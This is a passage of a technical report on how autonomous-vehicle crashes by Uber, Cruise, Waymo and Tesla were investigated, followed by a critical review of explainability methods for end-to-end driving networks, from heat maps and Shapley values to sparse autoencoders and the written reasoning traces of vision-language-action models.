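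The published root cause also came from a company-funded investigation, whereas in Tempe a public agency had the data. The safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024), who used the material for a case study, describes the technical part as a redacted 86-page document. Smith observes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains none of GM's. The technical findings may well be right, but an outsider can't rerun the software or read the redacted parts to check them.

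### Waymo and stopped school buses

When NHTSA investigated Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, it asked for material it could use to check the company's explanations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required video of each incident from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it. For crashes, the video had to continue until the vehicle was stably at rest, or for at least 30 seconds after contact if it never came to rest. That requirement would cover a second movement like the one in San Francisco.

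NHTSA also wanted Waymo to submit each video with a synchronised rendering of the system's planned paths, the predicted trajectories of other road users, and speeds. Waymo had to add "a brief explanation" of the decision-making that led to each collision or possible violation. If the renderings did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, the company had to supply further views of the perception, planning or other elements that influenced the decision. This request directly asks for explanations of individual manoeuvres, but it binds only Waymo, in this investigation.

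A week later, Waymo published a more specific cause than the "software problem" it had mentioned in public. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo says the features were older, but the behaviour appeared only with that release.

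This explanation includes a causal mechanism, which engineers could test by replaying the same bus encounters through the software from before and after the August release. They could also keep the new release and remove only the calculation about obstruction. If the car then waits, Waymo has found the cause of those cases. The recall report does not describe any such experiment. The explanation appears under the description of the defect, and the field for a description of the cause is blank.

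Waymo installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The correction prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over not obstructing others. But violations continued, and at least one seems to have had a different cause.

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

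A video of the street would show the car stopping and then passing the bus, much the same mistake as in the autumn. The record of the exchange with the agent points to a human error, and to a design that let the car proceed after one wrong answer. For the altered replay, engineers would need only to change the agent's reply to "Yes". The replay would not explain why the car had to ask. The software may have failed to recognise the lights, or it may routinely ask for confirmation.

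On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a check on whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents occurred after November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wants to establish what caused those that followed the recall fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but it is evidence about outcomes and can't show which causes Waymo has removed. A citation also requires someone to notice and report the violation.

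A company can reduce a risk before it understands the cause. In another recall, after problems around construction zones in 2026, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it could identify and address the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

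The comparison is a counterfactual claim in which Waymo replaces the driver and keeps the situation the same. The published speeds allow a rough check of what it depends on. Under constant braking $b$ over a distance $d$, the speed at impact follows from

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2bd.$$

If the car and the modelled human brake equally hard, the human brakes over only 37% of the distance that the car does. At 7 m/s², this means the human reacts about 0.3 seconds later. That delay alone could account for the car's whole advantage. A machine could plausibly react that much faster, but the result is then sensitive to how the human is modelled.

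Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, note that real drivers cannot achieve this because they always spend some time looking away from the road. The model is therefore a demanding benchmark for reactions.

It doesn't cover what a careful driver would have done earlier. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, distinguishes avoiding a conflict from responding once one has begun, and measures only the response. Koopman told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop. NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), centres on whether the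 car used appropriate caution, given the time and place.

The same formula gives an estimate of how much a lower speed would have helped. With speeds in miles per hour, $2bd$ is at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before reaching the girl. It would also have covered less ground before the brakes took effect. The estimate assumes that the car was in the same place when she appeared, and Waymo's speeds are approximate.

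That speed matters because of where the crash happened. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, places it in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one. The car would have left the slower zone roughly two seconds before impact. It hit the girl at 17 mph, within the limit there, but the report does not give its speed inside the slower zone. The legal limit is also a poor measure of what a careful driver would do there, with children still getting out of cars.

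Video from the school and the Waymo car has already changed the account of where the child came from. When NHTSA opened its investigation, five days after the crash, it described a child running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later said she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign, then crossed in front of that car and behind a Chevrolet Suburban. A driver passing a queue of parents dropping off children has more reason to expect a child than a driver passing a single parked car. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

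In June, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a model that could address the earlier part of the encounter. Whereas NIEON models when a human might react, ReD simulates how a careful and competent driver updates expectations, handles uncertainty about other people's intentions and chooses between braking and swerving. Waymo says ReD can also model how such a driver anticipates risks and avoids a conflict altogether. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published the underlying research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, and Waymo offers the research code for non-commercial use. An outside researcher could run the model on the Santa Monica crash, but only with a detailed record of the scene, which Waymo holds.

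The two human models estimate the speed at which a person might have hit the girl, and perhaps the speed at which a person would have approached. They don't explain why the Waymo car approached at 17 mph, which depends on its driving policy. Engineers could investigate that by replaying the approach with the school, the queue or the children removed. If the planned speed stayed at 17 mph in every version, none of those features had made the car more cautious.

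### The crash file in Benavides v. Tesla

Before investigators can replay a crash, they need to know that the data exist. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about the driver assistance system Autopilot, shows how much can depend on this. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, mostly in punitive damages.

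Within minutes of the crash, the car sent video and other data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered evidence of the upload from the car's Autopilot computer, after which Tesla located the data. The company said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything. It also maintained that the driver alone had caused the crash. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides the system's speed control.

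The file let experts reconstruct what the system had detected on the approach. Without it, the plaintiffs would have had to base their arguments about Autopilot mainly on the physical evidence and the driver's testimony. A right to disclosure, such as the one in the EU's new liability directive, would have helped them only if they could identify evidence that Tesla held. When a system stores its most useful data remotely, a log on the car recording the time and file name of every upload would help injured people identify that evidence.

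The jury had to apportion responsibility between the driver and Tesla, and the case also concerned how Tesla had designed and marketed Autopilot. The jury did not have to determine why a network had produced a particular output, so the file mattered as a record of what the system had detected, even though the file alone could not explain the system's decisions.

### What an end-to-end policy would leave behind

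Several of these findings relied on values that one part of the software passed to another. The table compares them with what investigators could expect from a single trained network that outputs only a path.

| Finding | Values it relied on | Available from an end-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe: the software failed to predict the woman's path | Classifications, stored tracks, predicted paths | Sensor data and a planned path that stays the same for too long |
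| San Francisco: the car moved off after the collision | Estimates of the woman's position, the point of impact and the car's location | Sensor data and a planned path that starts moving again |
| School buses, autumn 2025: the car drove on to avoid obstructing others | Predicted intentions and the calculation about obstruction | A difference in behaviour between two releases |
| Austin, January 2026: the agent gave a wrong answer | The question and the reply | The same, if the car can ask for help |
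| Santa Monica: the car hit the girl at under 6 mph | Speeds and video | The same |

Investigators could still establish the last two rows with a different architecture, because those rows concern messages and motion. For the first three, they could still establish that the car had behaved wrongly, and when, but they would lose the intermediate step from which engineers learned what to repair. Uber, for instance, changed its software to keep an object's track when the classification changes. With an end-to-end network, it might have collected more recordings of people walking bicycles across roads at night and retrained the network without knowing which step had failed.

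Readable values also have limits. Uber's log shows the classification switching back and forth between vehicle and unknown object, but it can't show what in the lidar data caused the switching. The classifications are still good evidence about the later steps, because the prediction software used them. An object list from an end-to-end network would be comparable evidence only if investigators had shown that the planned path depended on it.

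Altered replay can recover some of the information that an end-to-end policy does not log. In the school bus cases, engineers could replay the recorded images to such a policy with the flashing lights switched off, then with the stop arm retracted, then with the vehicles waiting behind the car removed. If only the last change made the car stay where it was, they would have found that the waiting traffic was causing it to drive on, much as Waymo found from its calculation about obstruction. But they would first have to think of testing the waiting traffic, whereas they would have got that lead from a logged calculation.

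Such a developer would have trouble answering NHTSA's request to Waymo. It could show the planned path and speeds, but it might have no predicted trajectories. To show what other elements "influenced the ADS decision-making", it would have to compute something from the network after the event or use the results of altered replays.

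## Explanations computed from the network

When the only record of a driving policy's decision is sensor data and a planned path, engineers can try to compute an explanation from the network itself. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affected the output. Shapley values divide the output among named features. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change to the input that would have altered the manoeuvre. Concept methods break the network's internal activity into features that people can name. All of these methods can produce an explanation even for a network that brakes for the wrong reason, so an explanation is worth little until someone tests it by changing the scene or the network.

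### Which methods researchers chose

Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, searched three databases in September 2023 and selected 84 publications. Their tables list 20 methods for end-to-end systems. Of these, 18 are "auxiliary explanations", which the driving software produces as a by-product. These are mostly heat maps and attention weights, and sometimes text or a readable map of the scene. The other two methods train a separate model, one to generate altered images and one to mark important pixels. The review also covers networks with built-in human-readable concepts, but mainly for perception tasks such as recognising traffic signs.

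Auxiliary explanations take little computation to generate and work with most networks, which helps explain their popularity. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that researchers usually evaluated them only superficially. They also warn that a feature's importance score is not the same as its causal effect, because researchers can often alter the scores without changing the network's output.

Better tests have become possible since that search because image-editing models can now remove a pedestrian from a recorded scene fairly convincingly, and researchers have applied a concept method from language models to driving policies. Heat maps are still used alongside both.

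### Gradient heat maps

The simplest heat map is a picture of the partial derivatives that made the EU's rule on input variables so hard to satisfy. If $f(x)$ is the deceleration that the network plans for image $x$, the map is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

with one value for each number in the image. Software draws large values as bright spots. For the collision at dusk, in which a car took 1.8 seconds to start braking for a pedestrian in a dark coat, engineers could compute the map for the moment the braking began and check whether the pedestrian lights up.

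A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change in an input, so it can miss an obvious cause. Suppose a pedestrian's visibility $x$ runs from 0 to 1 and the network brakes at $f(x) = \min(6, 10x)$ metres per second squared. At full visibility it brakes at 6 m/s², entirely because of the pedestrian, but the gradient is zero because a slightly less visible pedestrian would produce the same braking.

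Integrated gradients address this by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input $\bar{x}$, which represents the absence of the feature, to the real input:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of zero, the gradient in the example is 10 over the first 0.6 of the path and zero afterwards, so the method attributes the full 6 m/s² to the pedestrian. But engineers often use a black image as the baseline, which makes the factor $(x - \bar{x})$ close to zero for every pixel of a black coat. The map then shows almost nothing there, however strongly the network responds to the coat.

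Grad-CAM, which appears often in the review, works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer produces a set of coarse grids $A^k$, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient $w_k$ and adds them up, keeping only positive values:

$$E_{\text{CAM}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big).$$

The result is a smooth blob that people find easy to read. Many other maps show attention weights, which a transformer network computes when it combines information from different parts of its input. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that these weights can look right without being faithful.

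Even a faithful map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to. If the pedestrian is highlighted, the network could have responded to the person's outline, the contrast between coat and road, or a shadow. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that some features, such as lighting or weather, are difficult to show on a heat map. In one of the two driving models they studied, the design of the image-processing layers produced strong values in the centre of the picture, which could hide the real signal.

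Researchers commonly score heat maps by comparing them with regions that people have marked as important. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn did this for a policy in the CARLA simulator. They added a term to the training loss that encourages the network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image, and measured how well the resulting heat maps overlapped with reference regions. They report clearer maps and fewer traffic infractions. However, overlap measures plausibility, or how well a map highlights what a person would look at. They also correlated the strength of the map with the steering, throttle and brake signals, which comes closer to testing whether the policy relies on the highlighted regions but still shows only an association.

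### The randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes a simple way to catch some misleading heat maps. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the heat map after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the original network learned.

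A second test trained a new network on images with shuffled labels, so that it memorised the wrong answers. A map that explains how images relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their pictures changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture whatever the weights were. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, so anyone judging by eye could have missed the change.

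Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a street scene, it would highlight the pedestrians, cars and lane markings that an inspector would hope to find.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified this result by showing that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Researchers still use the test as a minimum check. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to networks that detect objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image classifier designed to be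 interpretable, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomized.

A saliency map that passes the test depends on the network's weights in some way, but it may still highlight the pedestrian when the network is braking for the car in front.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a driving network, the players are features of the scene and the winnings are the network's output. Suppose engineers can add or remove two features, a pedestrian and the lit brake lights of the car in front, and record the deceleration planned by each of two networks.

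| Features present | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Pedestrian only | 2 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Brake lights only | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Both | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. In network A, the pedestrian contributes 2 if added first and $6 - 5 = 1$ if added second. The brake lights contribute 5 if added first and $6 - 2 = 4$ if added second. The values are therefore

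$$\phi_{\text{pedestrian}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 1) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{lights}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 4) = 4.5.$$

They add up to 6 m/s², the full braking, which is one of the method's attractions. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

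Network B has the same Shapley values. The pedestrian contributes 0 if added first and 3 if added second, which averages 1.5, and the brake lights contribute 3 or 6, which averages 4.5. But on an empty road, network A brakes gently for a pedestrian and network B doesn't brake at all. An engineer who sees only the averages can't tell the networks apart, even though the difference could be fatal. The four measurements in the table show this difference, so they are more useful than the explanation computed from them.

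The engineer must also decide what counts as removing a feature. Removing the brake lights could mean switching them off or erasing the whole car, and the network may respond differently to each. Some combinations of features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output for them is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal driving.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and an image divided into 40 regions has about 1.1 trillion. Tools such as SHAP therefore approximate the values. Several studies in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues combined SHAP with a simpler model. In one, researchers used SHAP to find the important features for a car-following policy, then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to imitate the policy's decisions. Such an explanation is only as accurate as the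 imitation, which may be poor in the unusual situations that matter most. Kuznietsov and colleagues also warn that SHAP's results can be inconsistent with those of other attribution methods.

### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives good reason to expect driving networks to respond to the wrong things. In its example, a network learns to brake from recorded images of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The lamp is an almost perfect guide to braking in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake only when the lamp is on. It then scores well on the recordings but fails on the road, where the lamp stays off until the network brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered would have to respond to what is visible through the windscreen, such as a pedestrian.

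Giving a network more information can therefore make it drive worse. As evidence, de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game GTA V, in which researchers trained the same network with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
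| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the recorded drivers' actions better but collided almost twice as often as the network without it. A car that has been slowing down usually keeps slowing down, so its past motion predicts the next action without explaining it. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games, and performance fell there too.

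A faithful heat map would show a network's reliance on the dashboard lamp, which is in the picture, but not its reliance on the car's past motion, which many networks receive as a list of numbers. An engineer who looked only at the image could see a bright spot on a pedestrian and overlook the input that mattered most.

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues proposed solving this problem by experiment. If an observation has $n$ separate features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. They trained a single network to act on any of these sets, then searched for the right one by letting the network act in the environment or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

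Later, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrowed the problem to the previous action, which it identified as a widespread source of confusion, and removed the need for the network to act in the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) decided which features to hide by changing a system's starting state, without consulting an expert. They demonstrated this on a balancing pole and a two-jointed arm, which are much simpler to control than a car on a city street.

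### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. *STACHE* (2025) gives a definition for policies trained by reinforcement learning. If the policy $\pi$ chose an action in state $s_0$, the explanation is the nearest state in which it chooses another:

$$s^*_{\min} \in \underset{s' :\, \pi(s') \neq \pi(s_0)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; d(s', s_0),$$

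where $d$ measures the distance between two states. A driving policy that outputs a path needs an extra step to sort paths into manoeuvres, such as "stops" and "continues", because otherwise the slightest change in the path would count as a different action.

Suppose a simple policy brakes when the time to collision falls below three seconds. A car travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) is 45 metres from an obstacle, or 3.2 seconds away, and does not brake. It would have braked if the obstacle had been 3.3 metres closer, or if the car had been travelling 1.1 metres per second faster. Which change is smaller depends on how $d$ weighs metres against metres per second. Both explanations are correct, but an engineer who receives only one sees the effect of either distance or speed, not both.

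*STACHE* combines the counterfactual with a region of nearby states in which the action stays the same. After a crash, this would help engineers learn where the behaviour changes and how far the dangerous region extends. For example, they might find that a robotaxi keeps its speed for every shade of coat from black to mid-grey and brakes for anything lighter.

The definition works poorly for camera images, because the smallest change is often meaningless. Neural networks can switch their output after alterations to many pixels that are too small for a person to notice. Such an alteration satisfies the formula but gives the engineer nothing to repair. Researchers therefore restrict the search to changes that people can recognise. Kuznietsov and colleagues review one such method, by Zemni and colleagues, which generates images with slightly changed objects and records how the driving decision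 responds.

In the altered replays that investigators use, engineers must suspect that the coat's color mattered before they can test a lighter one. An automatic search can find causes that nobody suspected, but only among the features it is allowed to vary.

### Removing the pedestrian

Researchers can also make the same change in many scenes and compare the plans, instead of searching for the smallest change. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six publicly released driving policies. They edited recorded images with a pedestrian near the car's path in two ways. One edit erased the pedestrian and filled in the background. The other kept the pedestrian but darkened the image to resemble night.

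They checked the edits with a separate object detector, which found the pedestrian in all the original images, 89.9% of the darkened ones and 8.5% of those with the pedestrian erased. They also pasted similar patches onto empty road, and estimated from this that flaws in the editing accounted for 5 to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

For each scene they calculated the average distance between two planned paths over the next 2.5 seconds:

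$$\bar{D}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \lVert X_t - Y_t \rVert.$$

If a policy uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting, erasing the pedestrian should move the path much further than darkening the image. For all six policies, erasing the pedestrian moved the path only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did.

A path can also move without becoming safer, so Yang and colleagues tested whether policies actually avoided pedestrians in 246 scenes from Singapore. They ran each policy at the recorded speed and at 4 and 8 metres per second, which gave 4,428 cases. In 787 of these, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, so seeing the pedestrian should have mattered. The pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those 787 cases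 (1.9%).

The comparison also shows why some policies appear safe. DiffusionDrive rarely reaches the pedestrian because it plans to travel only about half as far as the human driver did. SimLingo, which was trained in a simulator, plans to travel more than twice as far as the human did. At 8 metres per second, its path hit the pedestrian's recorded position in 40.5% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 36.6% with the pedestrian erased. A collision score alone would rank DiffusionDrive above SimLingo, but it would not show that neither policy's result comes from responding to pedestrians.

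Some features of the experiment may exaggerate the problem. The car was standing still in most of the Singapore recordings, so a speed of 8 metres per second was an unusual input to combine with those images. The policies planned from recordings rather than driving, so they could not react a moment later. Lighting is also somewhat relevant, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark, but three of the six policies planned to drive faster in the darkened images, DiffusionDrive by 37%.

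These results come from research models and don't transfer to the systems that Tesla or Waymo deploy, but the method works on any policy that its developer can rerun. Yang and colleagues estimate that 14 images are enough to establish that lighting affects a policy more than the pedestrian does, and that measuring how well a policy responds to danger takes hundreds.

### Breaking internal activity into concepts

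Editing the scene shows what a network responds to, but not how it represents the scene internally. Concept methods are attempts to describe that representation. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, such as brake lights and wet asphalt, so its activity has no clear meaning. Dictionary learning searches for combinations of units whose activity has a clear meaning.

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that engineers train on the activity of the large one. It approximates the activity $x$ as

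$$x \approx Dz,$$

where each column of the dictionary $D$ is a pattern of activity and $z$ lists how strongly each pattern is present. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2$ while allowing only a few entries of $z$ to differ from zero. A scene might then come out as 0.9 of one pattern and 0.4 of another. If the first pattern is strong whenever a car is ahead, and the second whenever the road has yellow markings, the engineers can give them those names.

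Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, using NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Both models propose many paths, score each one and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for separate qualities, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, which makes it easier to examine. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the layer just before the model scores the paths, since everything that affects the score passes through it.
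2. Train a sparse autoencoder on that layer without changing the driving model.
3. Name the features by looking at the scenes that activate them most.
4. Replace each feature with its average value and measure how much each score changes.
5. Switch off features that seem to do harm, and measure the driving again.

The engineers tried dictionaries of 64 to 1,024 features and settled on one with 256, of which 64 could be active at once. Larger dictionaries generally preserved the driving score better, but they spread information such as the car's speed over many features and made it easier to memorise individual scenes. The list of concepts therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the engineers chose.

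Many features had recognisable meanings. Some responded to junctions and lane markings, others to straight roads, and several to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour. The fourth step showed that one "car ahead" feature influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, a confusion that probably arose because a car close in front often means that both cars are approaching a junction. Removing the rear camera's image from iPad made no difference to its features, so the model had apparently not learned to use that camera.

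For the final step, they chose GTRS feature 177, which had a negative influence on several scores, and two other features closely correlated with it. Switching off all three changed the results as follows, where 1 is the best possible value.

| Measure | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Sufficient time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
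| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496 because it reproduces the network's activity imperfectly. The improvement over the original model is therefore 0.069 rather than 0.096. This is still a considerable gain for a change that needed no retraining.

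The intervention is good evidence that the three features affect the driving, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them. Motzkus and Bernhard say only that feature 177 does harm, not what it represents, and they consider it infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning. The car also made 16% less progress. A car that travels less far has fewer chances to collide or leave the road, as DiffusionDrive's short paths illustrate, so some of the gain may come from general caution. Switching off three other features at random, or shortening every path, would have shown how much, but the paper reports neither comparison. The scores also come from planned paths in recorded scenes, not from a car that had to deal with the consequences of its decisions.

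### Testing whether a concept does what its name suggests

Naming a feature after the scenes that activate it assumes that the network uses the feature in the way the name suggests. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They built a planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the route, trained it on 250,000 samples from a Waymo dataset, and extracted features with sparse autoencoders.

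The features fell into four groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The researchers could recover the intended route from these groups alone with 98.3% accuracy. This is unsurprising, since the planner receives the route as an input.

The researchers measured how much the features depend on what the camera shows by recombining images, routes and past motion. The image accounted for 14.3% of the variation by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds came from the route and the car's own motion. The exact shares depend on which routes and motions the researchers combined, but the result fits the 2019 warning about networks that rely on the car's past motion.

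They then ran two experiments on the same features. In the first, they edited images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features became stronger or weaker. In one scene, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In the second, they left the image unchanged, strengthened one feature at a time and measured whether the planner braked harder. If a feature that responds to red lights is also part of the reason for stopping, the two results should agree.

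A feature's response and its effect on braking agreed in direction 61% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between the size of the response and the effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call the match positive but moderate, though a correlation this small is usually considered weak. They acknowledge that imperfect image edits may have obscured the relationship, and that they tested only planned paths from a single-camera model.

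Many features that respond to a red light thus have little to do with stopping for it. They may serve another purpose, or the planner may brake only when several of them are active together. An engineer who finds a feature that is active at every red light has a reason to run the second experiment, but can't yet call that feature the cause of the stop.

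## Explanations the driving model gives in words

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, process images, text and motion in connected networks. They output a written reason along with the planned path, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". When researchers edit this text and leave the images alone, the planned path usually changes little, and in some models the presence of text affects the path more than its content does. The written reason may therefore not be the actual reason the car braked, even though it reads like an answer to an inspector's question.

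### From camera images to text and motion

The best-documented line of these models is Nvidia's Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes three steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model takes these tokens and the car's recent motion and generates the reasoning trace, one token at a time.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, which define the next 6.4 seconds of driving.

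On a workstation chip, the whole process takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent generating a 40-token trace. The extra time matters in a car, and Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about this problem.

The action expert doesn't receive only the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that it draws on the language model's stored internal values for the images, the car's past motion and the prompt, as well as for the trace. If $o$ stands for everything the model observes, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the planned motion, then

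$$\pi_\theta(z, a \mid o) = \pi_\theta(z \mid o)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z, o).$$

The last term contains both the text $z$ and the images $o$, so the motion may depend on either or both. If the motion did not depend on the text, the term would reduce to $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, but the model would still output a reason every time.

### How the text can relate to the motion

Text and motion can be related in three ways:

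- The text determines the motion. If engineers replace "yield to the pedestrian" with "keep speed", the car keeps its speed.
- Both follow from a common cause. The images lead to the text and, separately, to the braking. The two usually agree, but editing the text changes nothing.
- The model adds the text afterwards, to fit a motion it has already chosen.

Jinkyu Kim and colleagues drew an early version of this distinction in their 2018 paper *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They called an explanation introspective if it was based on the driving network's internal state, and a rationalisation if it only justified the behaviour afterwards. To get introspective explanations, they trained the text generator to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving network. This made the text more likely to mention what the network was processing, but the network's attention to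 part of an image is weak evidence that this part caused its behaviour.

Alpamayo generates the text before the motion, but this order doesn't prove that the text influences the motion. The language model's internal values may already favour a manoeuvre before the first word appears, and the text may then rationalise it.

The text also can never fully determine the motion. "Slow down for the cyclist" does not specify where the cyclist is, so the action expert also needs the images. A reasonable test of the text's influence is to change its meaning and check whether the path changes to match. *NaviDriveVLM* (2026) observes that in most earlier systems the reasoning served mainly as an added explanation rather than as a step in controlling the car. It proposes a large model for the reasoning and a separate small one for the driving.

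### What the traces are trained on

Nvidia built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with traces that it calls a "chain of causation". It criticized existing datasets for including vague advice such as "be cautious", irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and causes that appeared only later in the video, which the driver could not yet have seen.

To avoid these problems, Nvidia fixed a list of 15 driving decisions, seven about speed and eight about steering. The person labelling a clip first watches two seconds of video and notes what might matter, such as a stopped car or a red light. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, chooses at most one decision of each kind, and writes a sentence linking it to the causes already noted. The sentence usually describes a moment about half a second before the driver starts to react. People label roughly a tenth of the data this way, and AI models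 such as GPT-5 label the rest.

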